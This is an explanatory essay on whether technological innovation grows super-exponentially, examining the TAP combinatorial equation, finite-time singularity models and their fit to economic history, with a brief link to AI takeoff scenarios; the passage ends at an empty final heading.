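# Does Technological Innovation Grow Super-Exponentially? The Evidence and What It Implies for Takeoff Models

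## What it means for innovation to grow faster than exponentially

Technological innovation is the addition of new tools, materials, methods and products to those people already have. Economists, historians and complexity scientists have long argued over how its pace changes. AI researchers have joined the debate because the answer bears on how fast technology could advance once machines do much of the inventing.

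Growth is super-exponential when its percentage rate rises over time, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose a society has 1,000 kinds of goods and invents 20 more in a year. Later, it has 10,000 kinds and invents 200 a year. It now invents ten times as many new goods each year, but growth is still exponential because the stock of goods grows by 2% a year at both dates, doubling in about 35 years. If the later society invented 800 new goods a year instead, the stock would grow by 8% a year and double in about nine years, and growth would have been super-exponential.

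Published results range from explosive growth to slowing growth. In *The TAP equation*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023) analyse a model that adds new items in proportion to the number of combinations of existing ones. The number of items stays nearly flat for a long time, then explodes. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that American productivity rises by roughly the same absolute amount every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. Both can be right, because the first result concerns the number of items and the second concerns productivity.

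### The growth types

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) classifies the standard cases of growth with the equation dy/dt = k·y^r, where y is the quantity, dy/dt is the amount it gains per year, and k is a constant. The exponent r sets how strongly growth depends on the current level of y.

- With r = 0, growth is linear. The quantity gains the same amount each year, and its percentage rate falls as it gets bigger.
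- With r between 0 and 1, the yearly gain rises but the percentage rate still falls. An exponent of one half, for example, gives growth with the square of time.
- With r = 1, growth is exponential and the percentage rate is constant.
- With r above 1, growth is hyperbolic. The percentage rate rises with the level, and the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date.

To find that date, write r as 1 + ε, with ε above zero:

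dy/dt = a·y^(1+ε)

Divide both sides by y^(1+ε) and integrate from time 0, when the quantity is y0:

y0^(−ε) − y^(−ε) = a·ε·t

Solving for y gives

y(t) = (y0^(−ε) − a·ε·t)^(−1/ε)

The expression in the bracket shrinks by the same amount every year. Since the exponent outside is negative, y shoots up as the bracket nears zero, which happens at

t* = 1/(a·ε·y0^ε)

Mathematicians call t* a finite-time singularity.

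With y0 = 1, a = 0.02 and ε = 0.5, the quantity starts out growing at 2% a year and becomes infinite in year 100. This ε is close to the 0.55 that Roodman (2020) estimates for world output since 10,000 BCE in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. The first doubling takes about 29 years, the next 21, then 15, 10 and 7. Each takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a century. Under steady 2% growth, every doubling would take about 35 years.

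| Year | Linear | Exponential at 2% | Hyperbolic, ε = 0.5 | Growth rate of the hyperbola |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 25 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.7% |
| 50 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 4% |
| 75 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 16 | 8% |
| 90 | 2.8 | 6 | 100 | 20% |
| 99 | 3 | 7.2 | 10,000 | 200% |

After 25 years the hyperbola is only 8% above the exponential, a gap that could be within ordinary measurement error. The date of the singularity is also very sensitive to ε. With the same starting rate of 2%, the singularity is 500 years away if ε is 0.1 and 5,000 years away if ε is 0.01.

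No real quantity becomes infinite, so Ord treats the singularity as a sign that the model must stop matching reality before then. He points out that exponential models have a similar weakness, because many exponentials turn out to be the first part of an S-curve. If the hyperbola in the example held until year 90 and then failed, it would still have described a hundredfold rise far better than an exponential could.

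Super-exponential growth also need not be hyperbolic, so rising growth rates alone do not establish a singularity. In the equation dy/dt = y·log(y), the percentage growth rate is log(y), which rises without limit but too slowly for y to become infinite in finite time. Instead, y grows as a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially. Ord shows that if a quantity grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continues, it grows as e^(0.05t²) and stays finite at every date.

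### Why a hockey stick proves nothing

Cortês and colleagues call the plateau and blow-up of their model a "hockey-stick" shape and remark that it seems to match many real phenomena. But a plot of plain exponential growth has the same shape.

Growth at a constant rate can look as if it suddenly takes off, and the apparent turning point depends on where the chart ends. On a chart with a linear vertical axis scaled to fit the final value, 1,000 years of steady 2% growth stays below 1% of the chart's height until about year 770, and half of the total rise comes in the last 35 years. A viewer would think that something changed around year 900. If the same chart ends at year 500 and is rescaled, the curve looks flat until about year 270 and rises steeply near year 500.

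A logarithmic chart makes it easy to tell exponential growth from super-exponential growth. Its vertical axis gives equal space to equal multiples, so 1 to 10 takes up as much room as 10 to 100. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, super-exponential growth curves upwards, and linear growth flattens out. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) plots gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) this way. Gross world product rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars, and the line curves upwards. At a steady growth rate it would have doubled about every 780 years, but the latest doubling took 19 years.

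The other test is to plot the growth rate against the level and leave dates out altogether. An exponential gives a flat line. Linear growth gives a falling curve, with the rate halving each time the level doubles. A hyperbola gives a rising one and, if both axes are logarithmic, a straight line of slope ε. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, made such a plot for world population. About 4 million people were alive in 10,000 BCE, and their number was growing by 0.0045% a year; by 1960 there were 3 billion, growing by 2%. The level rose about 750-fold and the growth rate about 450-fold, not far from the strict proportionality that ε = 1 would require. (The early figures are rough, and the rate has fallen since the 1960s.)

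Growth rates fluctuate more than levels do, so this plot looks noisier. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, still prefers it because the usual alternative requires an arbitrary choice. That alternative uses logarithmic scales on both axes and counts time backwards from the singularity. A hyperbola also becomes a straight line on this chart, but the analyst must choose the singularity's date before plotting, and how straight the line looks depends on that date.

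An upward bend on a logarithmic chart shows that the growth rate rose, but not whether it rose smoothly or in a few jumps. Hanson, for example, describes the history of world product as three exponential phases, each far faster than the last, rather than as a hyperbola. A straight line doesn't rule out an explosion later. In one variant of the model by Cortês and colleagues, growth is almost perfectly exponential and then explodes without warning. Whether a process has a singularity depends on how it behaves at levels nobody has yet observed, so no finite set of data can settle the question.

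### What exactly is growing

People who argue about the growth of technology may have any of seven quantities in mind.

- Kinds of goods: how many distinct products exist at a given date.
- New inventions per year: the flow that adds to the stock of things invented.
- Patents: the legal record of inventions, which also depends on patent law and on how readily inventors file.
- Total factor productivity (TFP): the usual economic measure of technology. Economists do not observe it directly. They take the growth of output, subtract what additional capital and labour account for, and attribute the rest to TFP, as The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* explains.
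- Output: the value of goods and services produced, which for the whole world is gross world product.
- Output per person: a rough measure of living standards.
- Population: for most of history, the main thing that better technology increased.

Writers easily switch between different measures of innovation. Cortês and colleagues mention earlier work that applied the same combinatorial equation to output per person, the variety of manufactured goods and the family tree of American patents. These three quantities do not necessarily have the same kind of growth.

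The number of inventions per year can rise forever while the percentage growth of the total stock of inventions falls towards zero. This happens if inventors produce 100 new things this year, 101 next year, 102 the year after and so on. A rising number of inventions per year is therefore weak evidence even for exponential growth of technology.

The measured growth rate also depends on what is counted. In figures Hanson collects from the historian Derek de Solla Price, the number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years from 1750, "important" discoveries every 20 years, and American engineers every 10. Over 60 years, those rates give 16 times as many journals, 8 times as many important discoveries and 64 times as many engineers. World product in 1750 was doubling about once a century.

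These are all exponentials at different speeds, but a change of measure can also change the type of growth. If productivity rises with the logarithm of the number of known techniques, an exponential increase in techniques yields only a linear increase in productivity. But if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm does too. This is why Ord finds that the choice of measure often determines whether growth counts as super-exponential, but much less often whether it has a singularity.

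Better technology can raise population instead of income per person. In Kremer's simplest model, it lets the land feed more people, and population rises until income per person is back where it started. More people have more ideas, so population grows faster than exponentially while living standards stay the same. Income per person is therefore not a useful measure of technological progress in this model.

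Roodman notes that US output per person has grown at a remarkably steady average of 1.7% a year since 1820, although world output accelerated over the long run. A feedback loop between output and population that has since weakened could explain both. If new ideas get harder to find, as *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues, the population must grow exponentially just to keep growth exponential. Where more output also leads to more people, the same model gives super-exponential growth. In rich countries, more output no longer leads to more children, so steady growth since the late nineteenth century does not refute the model.

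In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), the number of patents grows rapidly until about 1860 and exponentially afterwards, while world population grows hyperbolically until the mid-twentieth century.

Total factor productivity (TFP) has grown the most slowly of these measures, at least recently. Jones and colleagues set American TFP at 1 in 1947 and find that it has gained about 0.025 a year since. Its growth rate was therefore 2.5% at the start and 1.25% forty years later, when TFP had doubled. Output per hour of work can still rise by a larger amount each year, because firms also accumulate capital. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) covers a longer period and finds that the yearly gain in TFP changed in the late 1600s, in the early 1800s and around 1930.

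Some people dispute that TFP grows linearly. A commenter in the forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth* points to a reanalysis in which exponential models do better over longer periods, and in which the linear model's advantage on recent data comes mostly from how each model treats random error. Neither side of this dispute finds super-exponential growth in modern TFP, so anyone who expects explosive growth from here has to explain what would change.

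### Takeoff

AI is the usual candidate. Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and growth models differ on how long that would take. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Economists tend to look for the effect in output. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* quotes a definition of transformative AI as AI that makes gross world product grow by 20–30% a year, about ten times the current rate. Forecasters usually reserve "explosive growth" for rates above 30%, at which the economy doubles in under three years, while theorists use the same phrase for hyperbolic growth, whatever its present rate. A fast takeoff does not require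 hyperbolic growth. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else about the growth curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

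## The TAP equation and why it explodes

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. In a post on the website of the public radio station WEKU (2011), he describes a flask of 1,000 kinds of organic molecules. Its adjacent possible is the set of new kinds that could form in one reaction step. Once some of those exist, they can react too, which brings further molecules within one step. In an example from ProSocial World (2025), hafted axes (blades fixed to a handle) were in the adjacent possible hundreds of thousands of years ago, but trains were not. The steam engine later brought locomotives within reach, and trains followed.

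Nobody can list an economy's future inventions in advance. Kauffman (2003) points out in *The Adjacent Possible* that the Romans hurled heavy rocks at their enemies but had no idea of cruise missiles. The TAP equation, named after the Theory of the Adjacent Possible, avoids this problem by including only the number of items and the number of ways to combine them, not what the items are.

### The terms of the equation

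Let M be the number of items at some date. Cortês and colleagues calculate the number one step later as

M(t+1) = (1 − μ)·M(t) + Σ α_i·C(M(t), i)

where the sum runs over every combination size i, from 2 up to M(t).

The first term is the number of items that survive. The extinction rate μ is the share that drops out of use in each step, as horse-drawn carriages did after cars arrived. With 1,000 items and μ = 0.01, 990 survive.

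The sum is the number of new items. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of M, and α_i is the fraction of those combinations that produce something new in one step. α_i usually falls as i rises, because five things are harder to combine than two. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) gives an early version of the equation. Its example of a pair is the airplane, which combined the glider with the internal combustion engine. It starts the sum at i = 1 to also include changes to a single item, such as a better hand axe.

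The number of combinations rises far faster than the number of items:

| Items | Pairs | Triples | Fours | All combinations of two or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 26 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 4,845 | 1,048,555 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 | 91,390 | 1.1 trillion |

The last column is 2^M − M − 1. A set of M items has 2^M subsets, and the column excludes the empty subset and the M subsets that contain a single item.

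Suppose every combination succeeds (α = 1 for all sizes) and nothing goes extinct (μ = 0). Two items form one pair, so after one step there are 3. Three items form three pairs and one triple, making 7. Seven items form 120 combinations, making 127. The next step gives 2^127 − 1, or about 10^38, and the one after that gives a number with more than 10^37 digits.

This run counts some items more than once, because the original pair produces the same offspring again at every step. Cortês and colleagues correct for the repeats and get 2, 3, 6, 59 and then about 6 × 10^17, which is almost as explosive. There is no simple correction when only some combinations succeed, because it would require tracking which items already exist.

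### Why one more item at least doubles the options

A low success rate only delays the explosion, because each new item slightly more than doubles the number of possible combinations. Ten items have 1,013 combinations of two or more. With an eleventh item, all of those remain available, and each has a second version that includes the new item. The new item can also pair with each of the 10 old ones, which brings the total to 2,036.

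Cortês and colleagues use this doubling to estimate the blow-up time, the number of steps until the explosion. If α is the same for all sizes and nothing goes extinct, a set that starts with M0 items gains its first new one after about

1/(α·(2^M0 − M0 − 1))

steps. The next item takes at most half as long, the one after that at most a quarter as long, and so on. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, infinitely many items would arrive within twice the time needed for the first.

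With 10 items and α = 0.0001, the first new item takes about 10 steps, so the blow-up should come by step 20, and in simulation it does. With 2 items and α = 0.01, the estimate is 200 steps, but the simulated blow-up comes at step 85. The estimate is too high for such a small set because a third item raises the number of combinations from one to four.

Extinction rarely changes the outcome. Losses are a fixed share of the items, whereas the gains per item rise as the set grows, so a set either shrinks from the start or soon outgrows its losses. The critical extinction rate is the one at which initial gains and losses are equal:

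μ_critical = α·(2^M0 − M0 − 1)/M0

For 2 items and α = 0.01 this is 0.005. Cortês and colleagues simulated extinction rates on both sides of it:

| Extinction rate μ | Steps to blow-up |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 85 |
| 0.001 | 94 |
| 0.004 | 167 |
| 0.0049 | 327 |
| 0.004999 | 686 |
| 0.01 | never, because the items die out |

Even with an extinction rate of 0.004999, within 0.02% of the critical rate, the blow-up comes only eight times later than it would with no extinction. With 10 items and the same α, the critical rate is above 1, so extinction could prevent the blow-up only by removing more items in each step than exist.

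Making large combinations less likely to succeed lengthens the plateau but does not prevent the explosion. Cortês and colleagues set α_i = α/a^(i−1), so each further item in a combination divides the success rate by a. Starting from M0 = 2 items with α = 1, the blow-up comes after 18 steps if a is 10, 144 if a is 100, and 1,392 if a is 1,000. For large a, their approximate formula for the blow-up time is a/(α·(M0 − 1)), which is proportional to a.

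When a is large, an extra item no longer doubles the growth rate. Nearly all new items come from pairs at first, and going from 10 items to 11 raises the number of pairs only from 45 to 55. If we keep only the pairs and treat time as continuous, the equation becomes

dM/dt = (α/2a)·M·(M − 1)

and M reaches infinity at time (2a/α)·ln(M0/(M0 − 1)). For 2 items, α = 1 and a = 1,000, that is 1,386 steps, almost the same as the 1,392 in the full simulation. The vast number of large combinations therefore has almost no effect on when the explosion comes.

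### Exponential growth that gives no warning

Many new things are modifications of a single old one. Cortês and colleagues mention a new beyblade (a toy spinning top) whose designer only wanted to fix a flaw in the previous model. Their two-scale variant adds a term α_1·M for such changes, with α_1 much larger than the success rate of combinations. On its own, this term gives exponential growth.

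Cortês and colleagues set α_1, the rate for single-item changes, to 0.01 and α, the rate for combinations, to one in a million. The number of items then grows by 1% a step until about step 210, when it reaches about 17, and then it explodes. At 10 items, combinations produce about 1% of the new items. At 17 they produce about three-quarters as many as single-item changes do, and at 20 about five times as many. Cortês and colleagues conclude that a blow-up is essentially impossible to predict before it is under way.

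This conclusion depends on allowing combinations of every size. If items could combine only in pairs, the growth rate would be α_1 plus an amount roughly proportional to M, so it would rise gradually. When the set was a tenth of the size at which pairs overtake single-item changes, it would already be growing 10% faster than through single-item changes alone, and an observer with good enough data would see the explosion coming.

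### The random version

The TAP equation soon gives fractional numbers of items, and it is unclear what it means to choose three items out of 7.4. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, avoid this with a random model in which the number of items is always whole and time is continuous. Each combination of i items produces new items at an average rate of α_i per unit of time, and each existing item disappears at an average rate of μ.

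The simplest case starts with two items, combines them only in pairs, and lets each pair produce one new item per unit of time on average. The first new item takes 1 unit. Three items form three pairs, so the next takes 1/3. Four items form six pairs, so the one after takes 1/6, and the next 1/10. The infinite series of these average waiting times adds up to 2, so infinitely many items appear within 2 units of time on average.

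In general, n items produce new ones at the rate

λ_n = Σ α_i·C(n, i)

where i now starts at 1. The average wait for the next item is 1/λ_n. Without extinction, the expected time to the explosion is the sum of these waits:

E[T] = Σ 1/λ_n, for n from M0 to infinity

If pairs or larger combinations are possible, λ_n grows at least as fast as n², so the expected time to reach infinity is finite. The variance of that time is the sum of 1/λ_n². If items can only change one at a time, λ_n is proportional to n. The sum of 1/n diverges, so growth is exponential and never reaches infinity in finite time.

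In an example from Steel and colleagues with 10 initial items and α_i = 0.01^i, the expected time to the explosion is 241.7 units. The standard deviation is 12.3, so chance typically shifts the time by only about 5%. By the same formula, the set takes an average of about 195 units to reach 100 items, but only about 0.7 units to go from 500 items to the explosion. Steady growth of 1% per unit would take about 230 units to go from 10 items to 100, so most of the "plateau" in this example is nearly exponential growth that looks flat on a chart with a linear scale.

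Steel and colleagues prove that when items can also disappear, every run ends in either explosion or extinction, and the expected time until this happens is finite. A set may stay at a modest size for a while, but random changes eventually either shrink it to zero or make it large enough that gains overwhelm losses. The proof relies on losses rising in proportion to the number of items while gains rise at least with its square. If losses rose as steeply as gains, the set could stay near one size for a very long time.

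They simulated the same example with μ = 0.01. Of 10 runs, 7 exploded and 3 died out. The outcome was uncertain because single-item changes add about 1% per unit of time and extinction removes 1%, so early growth depends on a few successful pairs. Runs that reached about 100 items exploded soon afterwards. Halving the extinction rate would have reduced the probability of dying out to at most 1 in 1,024, according to a bound that Steel and colleagues derive.

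### What happens when the sum stops at pairs or fours

In their simulations, Steel and colleagues stop the sum at combinations of four items, because the larger terms soon become unmanageable. Koppl and colleagues also stop at four when they fit the equation to world output. This changes the type of growth. For large M, the number of pairs is about M²/2 and the number of fours about M⁴/24, so in continuous time the equation approaches

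dM/dt = (α_2/2)·M² or dM/dt = (α_4/24)·M⁴

Both are ordinary hyperbolic growth, with exponents of 2 and 4.

| Largest combination allowed | Growth for large M | When the time left before the singularity halves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One item | proportional to M | there is no singularity |
| Two items | proportional to M² | M doubles |
| Four items | proportional to M⁴ | M rises by 26% |
| No limit, equal α for all sizes | proportional to 2^M | M rises by 1 |

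Under the full equation (last row), a set that starts with 10 items has only about 20 with a thousandth of the time left before the explosion, and about 30 with a millionth left. This curve describes human technology poorly, because people had accumulated thousands of kinds of tools before the Industrial Revolution. For a plateau at 1,000 items, α would have to be below about 10^−298. Any realistic application therefore needs either a cut-off or success rates that fall steeply as combinations get larger.

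Growth can take a long time to reach its final exponent. In the example with α_i = 0.01^i, pairs overtake single-item changes at about 200 items, triples overtake pairs at about 300, and combinations of four overtake triples at about 400. The success rates that Koppl and colleagues use fall much less steeply with combination size, so in one of their fits, which starts with 50 goods, combinations of four already account for about 85% of the first new goods.

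With a cut-off, recombination still explains why the exponent might be above 1, but the cut-off determines its value. Steel and colleagues chose a cut-off of four for numerical simplicity, not because inventions have at most four ingredients. If the number of items rises tenfold, its growth rate rises about tenfold when only pairs can combine, but about a thousandfold when growth comes mainly from combinations of four.

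### Singularities in continuous and stepwise time

In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto convert the TAP equation to continuous time and keep different terms of it for two different histories. For major events in the history of life and civilisation, they allow combinations of every size. The number of events per year then follows a hyperbola, and the total number of events follows only the logarithm of that hyperbola. For world population, they keep only combinations of two, so the population itself follows a hyperbola. They argue that earlier writers were wrong to attribute both patterns to the same process.

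The curves fit, but the case for using pairs to model population is weak. It takes two people to have a child, but births do not rise in proportion to the number of possible couples. People in a city of two million do not have twice as many children each as people in a city of one million. Growth proportional to the square of population needs another explanation, such as larger populations having more ideas.

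They also argue that singularities come from treating time as continuous. They fit the continuous model to a list of 27 milestones, from the first stars to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, and get a singularity in about 2058, give or take 18 years. They then use a stepwise model, which moves forward one milestone at a time, to predict the next two for 2045 and 2065, although they call the second date purely speculative. Since 2065 is later than 2058, they conclude that the concept of a singularity doesn't apply to the stepwise model.

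But their own procedure leads to another singularity. Each interval between milestones is about 66% as long as the one before. If this continued, infinitely many milestones would occur before about 2103. Counting in whole numbers doesn't remove the singularity either, since Steel and colleagues' random model does this and can still explode in finite time. A fixed time step does remove it, but the numbers still become absurdly large, as in the run that reaches 10^38 after four steps.

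Their warning about predicted dates is more convincing. They fit the same model to another list, of 20 transitions in the history of life and civilisation, using data up to 1950, and got a singularity at about 2016, a date that had already passed. They add that Charlemagne, using the data of his day, would have forecast a singularity 300 years ahead, and Napoleon one 30 years ahead.

### When old inventions stop being useful

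Obsolescence can prevent the explosion if it works differently from the extinction rate in the TAP equation. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) models innovation as combining k inventions at a time, with older inventions less likely to contribute. An invention's age is measured by how many others have come after it.

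In one version, usefulness declines slowly, in proportion to age^(−γ). The number of inventions N then grows as

dN/dt ∝ N^(k·(1−γ))

This has a singularity only if k is greater than 1/(1 − γ). Growth explodes with pairs (k = 2) if γ is below one half, and with combinations of four (k = 4) if γ is below three quarters.

In the other version, usefulness declines exponentially, and only about the latest 1/γ inventions remain usable. With γ = 0.000002, the usable stock levels off at about 500,000. For every k, growth looks hyperbolic at first but becomes linear, because the stock that inventors draw on stops growing. Solé and colleagues call the growing mass of unusable inventions a "black hole".

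In the TAP equation, the extinction rate μ removes a fixed share of items per step, and near the explosion new items outnumber the lost ones many times over. Under exponential ageing, by contrast, new inventions push old ones out of use, so faster invention also means faster obsolescence. Real technology is probably in between. Much of it becomes obsolete, but people still use the needle, which is about 60,000 years old.

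*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* also contains a combinatorial model without ageing or a singularity. Bellina and his co-authors treat each American patent as a combination of technology codes, the categories that the patent office assigns to inventions. The number of patents in the model grows exponentially with the number of codes. The number of codes grew roughly linearly until about 1980, so patents grew exponentially over time. Growth does not explode because new patents do not create new codes, and combination leads to a singularity only if its products are themselves combined further.

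### What the equation leaves out

The TAP equation has no term for the number of inventors. A constant α means that people find the same fraction of successful combinations in every step, however many there are to try. Steel and colleagues put the number of different goods today in the billions. One billion goods form about 5 × 10^17 pairs, and eight billion people each testing one pair a day would need about 170,000 years to try them all. If search cannot keep up, α must fall as M rises. In the version with only pairs, growth slows to exponential if α falls in proportion to 1/M.

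Innovation in the TAP equation also uses no resources. *Reaction Diffusion TAP* (Andrecut, 2023) adds a ceiling on the number of items and a stock of resources that innovation uses up. If resources regrow quickly, the model produces a hockey-stick curve that ends in a plateau. If they regrow more slowly, innovation and resources rise and fall in cycles. If they regrow more slowly still, innovation collapses after a short burst.

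The TAP equation accounts for usefulness only through the success rate. Koppl and colleagues count a new good only if it is worth more than what people give up to make it, but every good that passes this test adds one to M, whether it is a slightly better needle or a space station.

In his 2003 talk, Kauffman originally suggested that ecosystems explore the adjacent possible as fast as they can without destroying their own organisation, and that internal mechanisms may limit their speed. Cortês and colleagues also see a need for a limit. They propose subtracting a term to represent the limited number of people who can generate and test inventions, similar to the term proportional to the square of a population that ecologists often subtract to represent competition for resources. They leave for future work whether this would moderate the later stages of the explosion.

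## The TAP equation as an account of the Industrial Revolution

For most of recorded history, world output per person stayed between about $450 and $700 a year (in 1990 dollars). It began to climb with the Industrial Revolution, and by 2008 it was over $7,600. Scholars have credited Calvinism, the institutions that followed England's revolution of 1688, a new respect for merchants, and many other special causes. Koppl and colleagues (2018) argue that no special cause is needed. In their view, people have modified and combined goods in the same way since they first fixed stone blades to handles about 300,000 years ago, so takeoff was certain to come eventually, and its arrival in England around 1800 was largely an accident.

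They call this explanation "deflationary" because it makes the rival causes unnecessary. None of those rivals has won general acceptance, and a mechanism that works without patent law or research laboratories can apply to the Stone Age as well as the Industrial Revolution. In *Explaining Technology*, Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues (2023) extend the argument to book length, call the explosion inevitable, and test the model against American patents, the growing complexity of tools and 2,000 years of world output.

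### From goods to output

To get from the number of goods to the size of the economy, Koppl and colleagues put M into a standard production function:

Y = M·K^(1/3)·L^(2/3)

Here Y is world output, K is capital and L is labour, assumed equal to population. M takes the usual place of total factor productivity, so doubling the number of kinds of goods doubles the output from the same capital and labour. In each step, people save a quarter of output and turn it into capital, while 6% of existing capital wears out.

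M follows the TAP equation without extinction and with combinations of at most four goods. The chance that a given set of i goods produces a new one in a step is P/(6i)², with P at about 0.0006. That is 1 in 60,000 for modifying a single good, 1 in 240,000 for a pair, 1 in 540,000 for three goods and 1 in 960,000 for four. The simulation begins in AD 1 with 170 million people and either 50 or 88 goods. Koppl and colleagues take later population from historical estimates instead of generating it in the model. They report a reasonable fit to world output up to 2015.

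### The printed values explode too soon

Fifty goods allow 50 possible modifications and form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and 230,300 sets of four. Multiplying each of these counts by its success rate and adding the results gives 0.28 new goods in the first step. The number of goods explodes after about 65 steps. If a step is a year, the Industrial Revolution should have happened before AD 70.

| Goods in AD 1 | New goods in the first step | Steps to the explosion | Step length that puts the explosion near 2015 | P needed if a step is one year |
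| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.28 | about 65 | about 31 years | about 0.00002 |
| 88 | 2.65 | about 14 | about 140 years | about 0.000003 |

The 2018 paper does not give the length of a step. Steps of 31 years would fix the timing of the run with 50 goods, but they would make the capital equation unrealistic. Koppl and colleagues take their saving and depreciation rates from the economics literature, where a 6% loss of capital per year is normal. A 6% loss over 31 years is only about 0.2% a year.

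The two starting points also need different values of P or different step lengths to produce a takeoff around the same date. If both are the same, a run that starts with 50 goods reaches 88 after about 50 steps and then follows the same curve as the run that starts with 88, so it takes about 50 steps longer to take off. The paper lists only one approximate value of P.

The list also omits starting capital, but the production function implies it. With 50 goods, it comes to about nine years' output. Depreciation then removes more than twice as much capital as saving adds, so the capital stock shrinks by about 3% in the first step. Yet Koppl and colleagues say they chose their parameters partly to avoid shrinking capital.

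The economist Diamond (2026) reports in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps* that the book keeps the same P, the same formula for success rates and the same limit of four. The book therefore has the same problem unless its steps last decades. It is still unclear whether anyone can reproduce the fit from the published values. The mistake may just be an unstated change of units, since a smaller P puts the explosion in the right century.

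### What a good fit would prove

Even a perfect fit would be weak evidence, because the date of the takeoff is an input to the model. ProSocial World's *Technological Evolution and the Inevitability of the Anthropocene* (2025), written by a co-author of the book, says Abigail Devereaux matched the model to world output almost perfectly by adjusting its parameters. Diamond calls this curve-fitting. He asks what evidence there is, apart from the better fit, that six in 10,000 plausible combinations succeed.

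The fit can't supply that evidence. P and the 6 appear in the formula only as P/6², so making P a hundred times larger and changing the 6 to 60 would leave the curve identical. Changing the length of a step also changes the required P. The data constrain only the overall speed of the process, and even that depends on the guess about how many goods existed in AD 1.

Population growth accounts for more than half of the rise in output between AD 1 and 2015, measured on a logarithmic scale. Population rose about 43-fold, while output per person rose between 11- and 17-fold. The population series already has a hockey-stick shape without the TAP equation. Koppl and colleagues also argue that population growth absorbed the gains from new goods until technology outpaced it, but the simulation doesn't test this claim because it takes population as given.

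The rest of the rise requires few goods. If capital keeps pace with output, the production function makes output per person proportional to M^1.5. A rise of 11 to 17 times then needs only five to seven times as many goods, so 50 goods in AD 1 become about 250 to 330 today. The number is somewhat higher if capital lags, but still in the hundreds, far below the billions that Steel and colleagues estimate. The M that fits world output is therefore an index of productivity, and the fit is little evidence of how many kinds of things people make.

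Diamond gives examples of output or knowledge growing without an increase in the variety of goods. Henry Ford used the assembly line to make large numbers of identical cars, which raised output without adding variety. As knowledge grew, the iPhone replaced Diamond's phone, music player and camera, reducing the devices he carried on trips from three to one. A model could allow for this by making productivity depend on M in some other way, but that would add one more thing to adjust.

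Running the model backwards is a harder test, because the claim covers hundreds of thousands of years and the fit covers two thousand. If P is chosen so that the explosion comes around 2015, and there were 50 goods in AD 1, then the model puts the time when there were 10 goods roughly 180,000 years earlier, which is a believable timescale for human prehistory. If there were 88 goods in AD 1, that time is about a million years earlier. Nobody knows which starting number is better, so the more believable result is only weak evidence for the model.

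Running the equation forward also casts doubt on it. Starting from 300 goods now, with steps of 31 years, the printed values give about 650 goods in 31 years and 8,600 in 62. Koppl and colleagues, like Ord, take a singularity as a sign that the model no longer applies. Diamond considers it a false prediction that they should admit to.

### Product variety and patent families

The book's other evidence does not rely on world output. ProSocial World offers rough guesses for the number of tools: a dozen or two about three million years ago, a hundred by 300,000 years ago, a thousand by 12,000 years ago, and millions today. If we take 18 for the first figure and one million for the last, the doubling time falls from about 1.1 million years to 87,000 and then to 1,200, which is clearly super-exponential growth.

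The same guesses fit poorly with the parameters chosen for world output. Between the second and third periods, the typical number of tools rises about a hundredfold and its growth rate about seventyfold, which is close to what combinations of two would produce. Combinations of four, which dominate the fitted model, would raise the growth rate about a millionfold. In the model's first step from 50 goods, only 2% of new goods come from modifications and pairs, although Koppl and colleagues' own examples, the axe and the airplane, are of these two kinds. ProSocial World concedes that past numbers of technologies are unknowable, so it is hard to judge how well any model fits.

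On complexity, the book compares the earliest stone tools, made of one piece, with a modern car, made of about 30,000. Diamond objects that a limit of four components rules out such a car, and even a pencil, which has at least five. But a component can itself have components, so eight rounds of combining four parts at a time are enough to pass 30,000. His stronger objection is that complexity also falls. Electric cars have fewer moving parts than petrol cars, and single chips have replaced many separate computer components. Koppl and colleagues acknowledge that they lack the data for a systematic test.

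The patent evidence is more exact. An American patent cites the earlier patents it builds on, so its descendants are the patents that cite it, the patents that cite those, and so on. Sergi Valverde, who also co-wrote the book, reconstructed these family trees for several million patents filed between 1835 and 2010. Most patents have few descendants and a few have a huge number, a pattern called a power law. Its slope is 1.30, so patents with 100 descendants are about 20 times rarer than patents with 10. In simulations of the TAP equation, the slope ranged from 1.10 to 1.35, depending on the parameters.

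This agreement supports the idea that inventions descend from combinations of earlier ones, but not that their growth is explosive, because a family tree doesn't show how long each generation took. The simulation could produce an identical tree with exponential or even linear growth if every new item took longer to arrive but the mix of pairs, triples and fours stayed the same. The citations are also an imperfect record of ancestry. Diamond notes that patent examiners, rather than inventors, add about 40% of them.

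### Was the takeoff inevitable?

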